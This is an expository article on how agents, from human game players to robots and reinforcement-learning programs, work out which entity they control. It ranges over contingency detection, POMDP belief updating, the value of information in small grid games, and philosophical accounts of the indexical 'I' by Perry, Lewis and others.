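# How agents identify which entity they control before pursuing a goal

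## The problem of finding out what you control

Self-identification is how an agent works out which body, object or character its actions control. Adults rarely notice doing this with their own limbs, but it becomes a real task when someone picks up a game controller, when a robot's camera shows several arms, or when a program has to act in a software environment that nobody has described to it. Psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers all study self-identification, sometimes under other names.

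Computer games provide the clearest examples. Suppose a player faces a large grid with four identical white squares and three coloured tiles, and has four unmarked buttons. She knows only that each press moves all four squares one step, that the buttons control the direction of one square while the other three move at random, and that landing on one of the tiles wins the round.

The player has to learn which square she controls, which direction each button moves it, and which tile wins the game. If each button stands for a different direction, there are 24 ways to match buttons to directions. With four possible squares and three possible winning tiles, she could be playing any of 4 × 24 × 3 = 288 games.

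A player controls one of four squares but doesn't know which one, or which direction each of her four buttons moves it. She presses the leftmost button. Squares A and B go up, C goes left and D goes right. If she knew that this button meant "up", she could rule out C and D. Without knowing that, she can't rule out any square, because C may be hers and the button may mean "left". She presses it again. A goes up and C goes left, but this time B goes down and D goes up. Each button always moves her square in the same direction, so she can rule out B and D. On the third press, A goes up again and C goes down, so her square must be A and the button must mean "up". The other three buttons could still be assigned to the remaining directions in six ways, and she has learned nothing about the tiles.

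All four squares are candidates. The one that responds to her input is the controlled entity, and the other three are distractors. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) describes games of this type and calls the task self-orienting. It presents the ability as worth studying because it may be what lets people adapt flexibly to new settings.

Any of the player's three unknowns can remain when the other two are settled. In a game with a single character and scrambled buttons, she knows which figure is hers but has to learn how to steer it. Another player may steer perfectly without knowing what she is supposed to reach. In some games, the question of which figure is the player's has no good answer, though it is still worth learning what the buttons do. *Disentangling Controllable Object through Video Prediction Improves Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists Breakout, Pong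 and Seaquest as Atari games with an avatar that the player controls. It lists Enduro and Time Pilot among the games that have no apparent avatar or in which an action changes every pixel on the screen.

### Agents, actions and models

An agent is whatever makes the choices, and its environment is everything it interacts with. An action is a choice, such as a button press or a voltage sent to a motor. The environment returns an observation, such as the next image on the screen. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent keeps an internal state z, and its policy π is the rule that turns this state into an action, a = π(z). After each new observation o, the agent computes a new z from the old z, a and o. Including the action in this update matters for self-identification, because a player who remembered every image but forgot her own button presses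 could not tell her square from a distractor that drifted steadily upwards.

A goal is what the agent tries to bring about. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, expresses the goal as a number called reward, which the agent tries to maximize over time. The player's game might give a reward of 1 for the winning tile and 0 for everything else.

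A contingency is a statistical dependence of an event on the agent's own action. Square A always goes up when the player presses the leftmost button and never when she presses any other. Square B goes up a quarter of the time whatever she does. Only A's movement is contingent on her action, though the two squares can move identically on a single press. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) use "contingency awareness" to mean an agent's recognition that it controls some of what happens around it. Their example is Freeway, an Atari game in which the player controls a chicken but not the moving cars.

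Two kinds of predictor can detect a contingency. A forward model takes an action and predicts what the agent will sense next, for example that pressing the leftmost button will make A go up. If the prediction keeps coming true for one candidate and failing for the others, the agent can conclude that it controls that candidate. An inverse model infers the action from the situations before and after it. Choi and colleagues train one to name the action that the agent took between two successive game images. In Freeway, the cars don't help with this guess but the chicken's step reveals the action, so the parts of the image that help are parts that the agent controls. Choi and colleagues point out that in Montezuma's Revenge, a press in the middle of a jump has no effect, so nothing in the image can reveal it. An inverse model may also find more than one thing, because it finds whatever depends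 on the action. A shadow moving with the chicken, for instance, would help with the guess as much as the chicken does.

### The minimal self

Psychologists and philosophers usually approach the subject through the "minimal self", the most basic form of self, which requires no memory, life story or self-concept. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher (2000) contrasted it with the narrative self, which people build from stories about their past and future. He divided the minimal self into the sense of agency, which is the sense that I am causing an action, and the sense of ownership, which is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that the moving body is mine. I have both when I reach for a cup. If somebody pushes me from behind, I still sense that the body lurching forward is mine, but not that I caused the movement.

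Gallagher proposes a mechanism that separates the sense of agency from the sense of ownership. When the brain issues a motor command, it also sends a copy to a forward model. A match at this stage, before any sensory feedback arrives, produces the sense of agency. A later comparison with the feedback produces the sense of ownership. A person whose forward model failed would feel the arm move and feel that it was theirs, but not feel that they had moved it.

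Not everyone separates agency and ownership so sharply. In *Reconstructing the minimal self*, de Haan and de Bruin (2010) argue that Gallagher's own examples show the two modulating each other, and they prefer a gradual distinction that allows for blends. A recent review by Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, keeps the two terms but describes both as strengthened by a match between prediction and feedback. In *The Mechanisms Underlying the Human Minimal Self*, Hafner, Hommel and colleagues (2022) judged that no truly mechanistic account of the minimal self existed.

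Control without ownership, the reverse of the push from behind, is the useful case for self-identification. A computer user controls a mouse pointer but doesn't take it for a part of her body. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, explain this through the body schema, the brain's working representation of the body's structure and position. The body schema requires a continuous body, so it can't include a pointer that moves at a distance. The player likewise controls her white square without taking it for a part of her body. Self-identification is therefore closer to agency than to ownership, the other half of the minimal self. But the sense of agency is an experience or a judgement, while which entity the player controls is a matter of cause and effect, so she may feel sure that she is moving square C and be wrong.

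### Faces, self-concepts and maps

Recognising one's own face or body is different from finding out which body one controls. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with separate conditions that show the difference. An AI model that takes in images and text controls a body in a simulated room but cannot see that body directly. In one condition, it has to find a mirror, see what colour its body is, and walk to the cube of the same colour. In another, it shares the room with one to six other agents, some perhaps of the same colour, and has to find out which reflection follows its own movements. This second condition poses the full problem of self-identification, because appearance may not be enough to tell the bodies apart. The white squares are the extreme case, because the player finds the one she controls even though they all look exactly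 alike.

The player also does not need a self-concept, which *Bodily disownership is associated with self-concept fragmentation* defines as the beliefs a person holds about their own identity and personality. A player who had forgotten her name and life history could find her square just as quickly.

Self-identification is easy to confuse with knowing your position on a map, because learning either often reveals the other. In a flat game, locating the controlled figure gives the agent its coordinates, so Choi and colleagues treat contingency awareness as a form of "self-localization". But a driver lost in a strange town knows which car she is driving without knowing where it is. The player with four squares can see all their positions and still has to find out which square she controls. Research on virtual reality also makes this distinction. *Body Ownership Affects the Processing of Sensorimotor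 Contingencies in Virtual Reality* (2025), for example, treats ownership, agency and self-location as separate components of the feeling of having a body.

### Three claims inside the two-phase picture

It seems natural that an agent first finds itself and then pursues its task. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a version of this two-phase picture in a lecture outline, *The computational self*. On her account, a thinker facing a new problem must identify the environments she could be in, locate herself in the relevant one, and frame the problem from there. In a 2023 preprint, Paul, Ullman and colleagues call this "centering" and add that people represent themselves as an agent in the environment while they do it.

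This picture combines three claims that need separate evidence. The order claim is that the agent finishes identifying the entity it controls before it begins pursuing a goal. The dependence claim is that a good plan depends on which entity the agent controls, regardless of when the agent learns this. The representation claim is that the agent has an explicit internal marker of which entity is itself. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) takes a position close to the representation claim, arguing that skilled human movement must rest on some representation of oneself as an entity acting in the world. Some philosophers doubt that acting requires such a representation.

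In a slightly different version of the game, the order claim is false but the dependence claim is true. Suppose the four squares start at the left edge of the grid, each in its own row, and the winning tile is at the right edge, halfway up. The player knows what the buttons do and which tile wins, but not which square is hers. She can press "right" immediately, because that brings her closer to the tile whichever square she controls. After several presses, only one square has moved right every time, so she knows it is hers and moves it up or down to reach the tile. The order claim is false because she started pursuing the goal before she had identified her square. The dependence claim is true because she has to finish by going down if she controls the top square and up if she controls the bottom one.

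Whether the player needs to find out which square she controls before pursuing the goal depends largely on the task. If reaching any part of the right edge won the round, pressing "right" would be correct whichever square was hers, and she could win without ever finding out. If the grid had pits, she might do better to make a few harmless test moves first, which would fit the claim that agents identify what they control before pursuing a goal. This would show that the order is sensible in a dangerous game, but not that acting in general requires it.

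Suppose the player is replaced by a program that has practised on many thousands of rounds and chooses each press directly from the last twenty images and presses, and that it too goes right and then turns the correct way. Something inside it must differ depending on which square it controls, or it could not turn correctly. The representation claim requires more than that, and correct play doesn't show whether the program meets the requirement. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a related case, whether a small neural network represents the fact that it is acting. The internal state must improve the network's predictions of what it causes, a simple linear readout must be able to recover it, and it must last without outside training to maintain it. A network could meet the first condition but fail the second if it used its own action in prediction without holding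 a record of acting that such a readout could recover.

### How reinforcement learning hides the problem

Most work on artificial agents starts from a formal set-up in which the agent never has to find out which entity it controls. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a task by a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles and skeleton, so the agent is only the part that chooses actions.

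There is some freedom in where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a driver, whose actions could be defined as the movements of the pedals and wheel, the torques on the tyres, the twitches of her muscles, or her choices of where to drive. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on where the observer draws its boundary. An observer of a person holding a stick, for example, may or may not include the stick. In practice, according to the chapter, selecting the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary. The designer makes that selection before learning starts, which also fixes what each action moves in the world.

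In Freeway, for instance, "up" is only a label to the learning program. The fact that "up" moves the chicken is part of p, which the designer supplies and the program never has to inspect. Trial and error makes rewarded presses more likely, and over many rounds the policy starts responding to the gap in front of the chicken. In a sense the program has then learned what it controls, but only implicitly, and it had to learn this only once because it controls the chicken in every round.

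In the four-square game, two rounds can show the same image but call for opposite presses, because the player controls the top square in one and the bottom square in the other. By the textbook definition, a state includes everything about past interaction that makes a difference to the future, so it must include which square the player controls, even though no single image shows this. A common simplification assumes that the observation reveals the full state, which leaves the player nothing to find out about which square it controls. Formal models called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) drop that assumption and include a hidden state. A designer can also make the program identify its square each round by choosing the controlled square afresh at the start. What the program learned about the last round's square then doesn't help, and it has to work out which square it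 controls from its first few presses.

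## Identification as a problem of inference

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six components. Four describe an ordinary Markov decision process: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a turns state s into state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a). A POMDP adds Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.

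In the game with four white squares, a state is a pair (x, i), where x lists the positions of all the squares and i is the label (A, B, C or D) of the one the player controls. She sees x after every press but never sees i. Suppose for now that she knows what the four keys do and which tile wins. Under T, square i moves one step in the direction of the key and the other three move at random. R is 1 when square i reaches the winning tile.

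*Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, uses the term "mixed observability" for problems like this, where the agent sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. Separating the two parts greatly reduces the computation. On a 10 × 10 grid, four squares that may overlap have 100 million possible arrangements, and any of the four could be the player's, so there are 400 million states. A general method would keep a probability for each state, but the player can see the arrangement, so she needs only four probabilities, one for each square. The mirror task of Ziliotto and colleagues has the same form, with the colour of the agent's body as the hidden part.

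### Updating a belief

The four probabilities make up the player's belief, written b(i). With no reason to favour any square, she starts with 1/4 for each. Suppose she presses key a and the arrangement changes from x to x′. Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

b′(i) = P(x′ | x, i, a) × b(i) ÷ Σⱼ P(x′ | x, j, a) × b(j)

P(x′ | x, i, a) is the probability of the new arrangement if square i is hers. The sum on the right runs over all four squares and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

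If the squares move independently, the player can use a shortcut. For each square, she divides the probability that a controlled square would make the move she just saw by the probability that a distractor would make it. She multiplies her old belief that she controls that square by this ratio, then rescales her beliefs to sum to 1. Suppose she presses "up". A controlled square always goes up and a distractor goes up a quarter of the time, so any square that went up gets a factor of 4 and any other square gets a factor of 0. If A and B go up while C and D go elsewhere, her beliefs change from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0).

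With perfectly reliable keys, she can rule out every square that disobeys. Her belief changes more gradually when the keys are unreliable. Suppose her square obeys 90% of the time and otherwise moves in one of the other three directions with equal probability. When she presses up, her belief in each square is multiplied by 3.6 if that square goes up and by about 0.13 if it doesn't. If only A goes up, her belief in A rises from 25% to 90%, and B, C and D keep about 3% each. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a similar case with a robot that knows which body it has but not where it is in a row of four cells. Its moves succeed 90% of the time, so until it sees the goal it can't completely rule out any of the other three cells.

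Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a correctly computed belief contains everything useful in the agent's history. Two players who hold the same belief and see the same arrangement should press the same key, even if their earlier presses differed. Researchers can also use the calculation as an ideal observer against which to score people and programs.

### How quickly one candidate stands out

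To work out how many key presses a player needs to find the square she controls, suppose that her square always moves according to her key presses and that each distractor is equally likely to move in any of the four directions, independently of the keys, the other distractors and its own earlier moves. Assume also that the player knows what the keys do, sees every move, stays away from walls and controls the same square throughout.

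A distractor matches one press with probability 1/4, and matches k presses in a row with probability 4⁻ᵏ. The probability that it has failed at least once is therefore 1 − 4⁻ᵏ. All three distractors must fail before only one candidate remains, which happens with probability

(1 − 4⁻ᵏ)³

This gives 42% after one press, 82% after two and 95% after three. She needs about 1.8 presses on average. Adding distractors slows her only a little. With 20 squares instead of four, three presses isolate hers 74% of the time.

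How the distractors move can matter more than how many there are. Suppose each moves up 80% of the time and otherwise moves in one of the other directions with equal probability, and the player knows this. Pressing "up" three times isolates her square in only 12% of rounds, because the distractors keep going up too. Pressing "left" once isolates it in 81%. A good test uses a movement that the distractors rarely make. If a distractor copied every move she made, no number of presses would distinguish it from her square.

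The entropy of a belief, H(b) = −Σ b(i) log₂ b(i), measures its uncertainty in bits. Squares with probability 0 add nothing to the sum. Four equally likely squares give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. In the original game with unbiased distractors, the expected entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.68 after one press and 0.18 after two.

The starting belief doesn't have to be equal for every candidate. If one is a little knight and the others are identical rocks, most people would guess that they control the knight before touching a key. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) uses similar guesses in a program. The program looks first for an object with a unique appearance, then for one that stays on the screen throughout, and only then for one that repeats its movement when the player repeats a key. It stops as soon as one of these criteria leaves a single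 candidate. This can save test presses, but if a distractor is the only unique-looking object, the program will choose it without checking any movement. A Bayesian player could start with a 90% belief that she controls the knight and lower it if the knight didn't respond to her key presses. If she started at 100%, no evidence could change her belief under Bayes' rule.

### When the first useful press is also the test

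A player can be very uncertain about which square is hers and still not need to find out. Whether she should try depends on the value of information, meaning how much better she could expect to do if she had it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that reducing uncertainty is worthwhile only if this value exceeds what an agent gives up to do so.

In one example game, a player controls one of two candidates on a large open grid, and each is equally likely to be hers. One is three squares to the left of the goal and the other is three squares to the right, all in the same row. She knows what each key does, and the candidate she doesn't control stays still. She wins by moving her own candidate to the goal.

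If someone tells her which square is hers, she needs three presses. Otherwise, she can start by pressing "right". Half the time, the left square moves towards the goal and she needs two more presses, three in total. The other half, the right square moves one step away from the goal and she needs four presses of "left" to reach it, five in total. The average is four, so being told saves her one press on average.

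She could instead press "up" first, just to see which square moves. Her square would then be three columns and one row from the goal, so she would need five presses in total, whichever square was hers. Pressing "right" first takes fewer presses on average and never takes more. It's both an attempt to reach the goal and a complete test of which square is hers, since only her square moves.

If we now add fatal traps one square to the left of the left candidate and one square to the right of the right candidate, pressing either "left" or "right" first would kill her half the time. Pressing "up" is safe, and she learns just as much from it. She can then move three squares sideways and one down, so she always wins in five presses. If someone had told her which square was hers, she would have needed three, so being told now saves her two presses.

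If the traps stay but the goal moves up one row, the safe test adds no presses, because the player has to go up at some point anyway. She presses "up", sees which square moves and takes it three squares sideways, for a total of four presses. Being told at the start which square is hers would not reduce that number, but she still has to find out, because she must go right with one and left with the other.

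In the final variant, there are no traps and the goal is an entire column, five columns to the right of the original goal. The left square needs eight presses of "right" to reach it, and the right square needs two. As in the earlier game where any part of the right edge won the round, she can just keep pressing "right" and doesn't need the information from her first press.

The table gives the average number of presses a player needs to win if she never risks a trap. The last column is for a player who can't see the squares move and only learns whether she has won. In the original game, for example, she presses "right" three times and, if she hasn't won, "left" six times, for a total of three or nine presses.

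| Game | Told which square is hers | Not told, but can watch | Not told and can't watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open row | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Traps beside both squares | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Traps, goal one row higher | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Goal is a column to the right | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all four games, the player starts with one bit of uncertainty and removes it with her first press. Knowing in advance which entity she controls would save her one press, two presses or none, depending on the game, so she can't decide from entropy alone whether to use a move on identification. The dependence claim is true in the first three games, where a player who can't watch does worse than one who knows which entity she controls, but false in the column game.

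A separate identification phase is optimal when acting on a wrong guess would set the agent back more than testing would, and no move towards the goal would reveal which entity it controls as safely. The trap game with the goal in the same row meets both conditions. Identification merges with goal pursuit when a sensible move towards the goal also reveals which candidate responds, as in the open row and the game with the higher goal. Identification is unnecessary when a single plan is best for every candidate. The claim that identification comes before goal pursuit is therefore true of good play in some games and false in others. Kaelbling and colleagues write that there is no distinction in a POMDP between acting to change the world and acting to gain information, because in general every action does both.

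### How sure is sure enough?

The trap game becomes less clear-cut if the player has a hunch. Suppose she believes with probability p that the left square is hers. Let winning be worth G presses, let each press cost 1, and let a trap end the round with no prize. Pressing "right" first has an expected value of p(G − 3) − (1 − p), because she either wins in three presses or dies after one. Pressing "up" first is worth G − 5 for certain. Gambling on "right" is better only if

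p > (G − 4) ÷ (G − 2)

If winning is worth 20 presses, she should test unless she is more than 89% sure which square she controls. If winning is worth 100 presses, that threshold rises to 98%. If she thinks both squares are equally likely, testing is better whenever winning is worth more than six presses. Acting on the likelier square without testing can do much worse. With p = 60% and G = 20, she would press "right" and expect a net gain worth 9.8 presses, while testing first would give her 15.

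Kaelbling and colleagues find solutions of this kind with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan that specifies the first action and what to do after each possible observation. Its value for a given belief is the average of its values in the possible states, weighted by the belief, and the tree with the highest value is optimal for that belief. In the trap game, a tree that starts with "right" or "left" is optimal when the player is nearly certain, and the tree that starts with "up" is optimal when the player is less certain. In the open row, starting with "up" is never optimal.

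An agent can also play optimally without keeping a running record of its belief. The best plan for the open row is to press right once, then press right twice more if the left square moved, or left four times if the right square moved. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent can carry out a policy tree like this from its observations, without updating a belief. A designer needs the variable i to work out the plan, but the agent following it may have nothing inside it that stands for "the left square is me" except its place in the plan. Modeling the task as a POMDP therefore doesn't settle the representation claim.

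Finding the best tree is hard. With four keys and two possible outcomes per press, a five-press tree has 31 decision points, so there are 4³¹ possible trees, about 4.6 quintillion. Most are useless, and good algorithms discard them early, but Ong and colleagues describe solving the problem exactly as computationally intractable in general. Designers therefore use approximations, some of which fail when the agent needs to gather information.

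One popular approximation, called QMDP, appears in teaching slides for the textbook by Sutton and Barto. It scores each action as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. According to the slides, it can't produce plans that act to gain information, though it can work surprisingly well. In the trap game, it correctly chooses "up" first, but only because "up" is safe for both squares. If the player also has a fifth key that does nothing, QMDP chooses that key instead. It scores the key as if pressing it once would reveal which square is hers and she could then win in three more presses, for a total of four. The press reveals nothing, so the calculation is the same on the next turn, and QMDP keeps choosing that key forever.

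The same slides describe a standard problem in which an agent has to gather information before pursuing its goal. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides a large reward. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, it is 85% sure after listening once and 97% sure if it hears the same thing a second time. Listening doesn't bring the agent closer to the reward, so identifying the right door is a separate phase from pursuing the reward. A player looking for her square has an advantage, because moving towards the goal usually also helps her test which square she controls.

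### Unknown keys

So far the player has known what her keys do. If she doesn't, the hidden part of the state becomes a pair (i, m), where m is one of the 24 ways to match four keys to four directions. With four squares, that makes 96 possibilities instead of four. Bayes' rule works as before, except that a pair remains possible only if square i moved in the direction m assigns to the key she pressed.

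As before, she learns nothing from her first press about which square is hers. The press still cuts the 96 possibilities to 24, because for each square that could be hers, the meaning of that key is now fixed.

For her second press, she can repeat the key or try a new one. If she repeats it, her own square must move in the same direction again, but each distractor has only a 1/4 chance of doing so, so she rules out all three distractors 42% of the time. If she tries a new key, her square must move in a different direction, but each distractor has a 3/4 chance of doing that too, so she rules out all three less than 2% of the time.

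Trying a new key nevertheless gives her more information, an expected 1.9 bits compared with 1.3 for repeating the old one, but most of it is about what the keys do. Always picking the most informative press would therefore be a bad choice if she urgently needed to know which square was hers. If she keeps repeating one key, finding her square takes exactly one press more than it would with known keys, so her chances of having isolated it after one, two, three and four presses are 0%, 42%, 82% and 95%. She still has to learn the other three keys, but she can do that while moving towards the goal.

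In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, an agent that doesn't know the rules treats its belief about them as part of the state and accounts for future learning when it plans. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends this framework to agents for which thinking takes time and energy. The paper applies the extension only to simple tasks in which an agent chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. The extension matters for self-identification because a player on a timer may do better by pressing a reasonable button than by working out the ideal test.

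### Control that switches

Many football video games automatically give the player control of whichever footballer is nearest the ball. The formalism of Ong and colleagues can describe this because it has a separate rule for how the hidden part of the state changes. That rule can depend on the old state, the action and the new visible arrangement. If control never switches, the rule leaves i unchanged.

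Suppose instead that after every press, there is a 10% chance that control passes to one of the other three squares at random. The player now updates her belief in two steps. First she weighs the evidence from the last press, and then she allows for a switch:

b′(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i) × b*(i)

Here b* is her belief after weighing the evidence, and P(j | i) is 90% if j and i are the same square and 3.3% otherwise. Even if a press proves that she was controlling A, she can be only 90% sure that she controls A for the next press. Her uncertainty is never below 0.63 bits when she chooses a key.

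She also can't rule out any square permanently. B may have failed to respond to her twice and still be the square she controls now. If she presses "up" and A goes left, she knows that control has switched and looks among the squares that went up. The order claim can't be true in this game because identification never finishes. The player can still win by moving the square that is probably hers toward the goal and watching for when it stops responding.

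### Centering and the enriched POMDP

L. A. Paul, Tomer Ullman, Julian De Freitas and Joshua Tenenbaum argue that people do something more distinctive than track one extra hidden variable. They define "having a self" as the computational ability to center oneself as an agent in an environment, and to re-center when a new problem comes up.

In the slides *Reverse-engineering the Self*, Zhou (2023) gives the example of waking up in a dark, unfamiliar room. Your problem is to find the light switch, so you feel your way past a bedside table and a lamp. Then you turn on the light, glance at the clock and realize that you're late for a meeting where you have to give a presentation. You replace the problem of navigating a dark room with the problem of getting to the meeting. Re-centering means replacing one model with another in this way, rather than making a small correction to the model you already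 have.

Their formal model is the enriched POMDP, or ePOMDP. According to Zhou, it divides the state into a world part, which represents where the objects are, and an agent part, which represents where the agent itself is. It sorts the things in the world into classes that constrain their behavior and value. It replaces the arbitrary transition and observation functions, T and O, with something closer to a physics engine and a process of perception. It also arranges actions in a hierarchy and lets the reward reflect factors such as harm and intention. Finally, it includes first-person and third-person representations, which the agent has to align. For example, someone reading a map has to understand that the dot seen from above represents them.

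The simplest literal version of this alignment redraws the picture around the agent. *Speeding up reinforcement learning by combining attention and agency features* (2019) does this on an 11 × 11 grid by shifting every row and column until the agent is at the center, row 6 and column 6. If the agent starts at row 2 and column 9, everything moves four rows down and three columns left. Anything pushed off one edge can reappear at the opposite edge, which preserves all the information, or the program can fill the gaps with zeros, which may lose some when the agent is near a border. Centering makes planning easier because a goal three squares to the agent's right calls for the same moves anywhere on an open grid. But the program has to know which object is the agent before it can shift anything. In the open-row game, a player who hasn't been told which object she controls would have two centered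 pictures, one with the goal to her right and one with the goal to her left, and wouldn't know which to use until she had pressed a key.

A second level of the model, called a meta-ePOMDP, chooses which problem to solve. In Zhou's summary, the agent switches ePOMDPs when it implicitly realizes that the current one no longer fits the world. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* implements this second level as a hierarchical Bayesian model and applies it to two sets of "centering games". The model explained features of agent-centered problem solving that alternative models did not, in particular how hard it is to search through the possible ways of representing a problem.

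In an ordinary POMDP, the pair (x, i) already separates where the squares are from which one is the player's, so dividing the world from the agent doesn't change which actions are best in any of the games above. A designer could also include the choice of problem by adding a hidden variable for which game the player is in. That works as long as the designer can list all the games beforehand and the agent has enough computing power to consider them. People seem to manage without such a list, and the enriched model is more useful as an account of how they find a workable description of their situation than as a new standard for choosing well once they have one.

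Another difference is that Paul connects her proposal to the study of centered worlds, in which a possibility includes both what the world is like and who in it you are. In these games, the variable i is an ordinary fact about which square the keys control, although it looks like a fact about who you are. A bystander who could see both the keys and the screen would apply the same version of Bayes' rule and learn i just as fast as the player. The POMDP doesn't distinguish the bystander's conclusion, "the keys move A", from the player's, "I am A".

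## Whether acting requires representing yourself

A bystander can work out that the keys move square A, but only the player can use this by pressing them. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what this difference consists of. Some hold that people can't act on a fact about themselves until they think of it in the first person. Others think that acting requires only the right connections between what an agent perceives and what it does. The representation claim, that an agent must have an explicit marker of which entity is itself, depends on who is right.

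### The shopper and the two gods

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it.

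Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and was about him, but he kept walking. A new belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings back the "I" that the name was supposed to replace. Other descriptions have the same problem. If he thinks that the only bearded philosopher in the store is making a mess, he will check his own cart only if he thinks that he is that philosopher.

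Perry then argues that having a belief about the right person isn't enough, because it also matters how he thinks of that person. Suppose he sees himself in a mirror at the end of the counter without realising it. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." His belief is about John Perry, but it would make him speed up rather than check his own cart. It also doesn't help to say that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry and false for other people. Another shopper who noticed the leak could agree that it was true for Perry, but she wouldn't check her own cart.

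"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, or where or when they use it, like "here" and "now". Perry calls it essential in this case because replacing it with another term for the same person ruins the explanation. His solution is to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" has a belief about a different person, but they are all in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their own carts. We therefore need to know which state someone is in to explain what they do.

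Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines a more extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so learning a new one means ruling out some worlds. The gods have already ruled out every world except their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. Yet neither can correctly say of himself that he lives on a particular mountain. Lewis concludes that to believe something is always to attribute a property to oneself. He calls such beliefs de se, meaning "about oneself".

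An objector might say that the gods do lack a fact, because there could be a second world exactly like theirs in which they have swapped places. Lewis replies that ruling out this second world wouldn't help, because a god who knew he wasn't in it still wouldn't know which of the two mountains in his own world he lived on.

The player with four white squares lacks an ordinary fact, that the keys move A. A manual could tell her this, so she isn't in the gods' position. For a case closer to theirs, suppose that two players sit at identical, unnumbered keyboards in front of one screen. Both have read that keyboard 1 moves A and keyboard 2 moves B. Each player knows how the whole game works but not which square to steer. A better manual might add that keyboard 1 is nearest the window, but this would help only because each player can see where she is sitting. Lewis makes the same point about Rudolf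 Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, who reads his own biography and a detailed description of the building. The books can help him find out who and where he is only because he can also see what is around him.

Sceptics think that Perry and Lewis have redescribed an old puzzle, usually credited to the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone can admire Cicero and despise Tully without knowing that they are the same man. Likewise, the shopper thinks about one person in two ways without realising it. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can resolve a puzzle like the one about Cicero, but not a puzzle about oneself. The two versions of the game support their reply. The manual tells the player everything she needs when there is one keyboard, but when there are two, she also has to look or press a key to find out which is hers.

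### What a marker of oneself does

Perry and Lewis discuss beliefs, so they leave open what a marker of oneself would do inside a working system. In *Saving the Baby* (2006), the philosopher Jenann Ismael answers with the example of a ship. She is responding to Daniel Dennett, who compared the mind to a termite colony, where termites build elaborate mounds without a master plan, each going about its own business. As Ismael reads him, Dennett thinks the story people tell themselves about an inner "I" plays no part in controlling what they do.

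Ismael's ship steers by a map. The crew take instrument readings and turn them into a position. A computer places a model ship at that position on the map, compares it with the destination and chooses a course. The crew follow that course, even if none of them understands where the ship is, and then take new readings. The model ship represents the ship itself, and if it were in the wrong place, the computer would choose the wrong course.

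The advantage is that the ship can use everything on its map from wherever it is. In a colony, signals go straight from the senses to a response. A ship with a map can respond differently to the same signal when its situation changes. It might sail towards a harbour light one day and away from it another day, when the map shows rocks in between. The four-square game could reward the same ability. If control passed from A to B, a program with a map would only have to move its marker, and everything it knew about the grid would still apply. A program that had learned separate reactions for each square might need a lot of practice with B.

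That makes a marker useful but not necessary. Ismael accepts that people and other animals do a lot without central control. Her ship also never has to find out which ship it is, because its instruments are on board. If it had only a satellite picture of four identical ships, it would need to turn its rudder and see which ship in the picture turned.

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, apply Perry's problem to a robot called JP-B4, which is leaking oil. The robot has a rule that anything leaking oil needs repair, and a procedure for getting a robot repaired: find it, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If the sentence "I am leaking oil" appears in its database, JP-B4 will look for something called "I" and report that it can't find it. If a programmer adds an exception to the procedure, so that the robot drives to the shop when the name is "JP-B4", then the sentence "JP-B4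 is leaking oil" will send it there. The name "JP-B4" then plays the same role for the robot as "I" does for an English speaker.

Anderson and Perlis therefore define a self-representation by its effect on action. For the name "JP-B4" to be one, JP-B4 must use it to represent something, it must stand for JP-B4, and any action that JP-B4 directs at "JP-B4" must affect JP-B4. For Perry in the supermarket, "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions but not the last, because if he set out to stop that philosopher, he would keep pushing his own cart.

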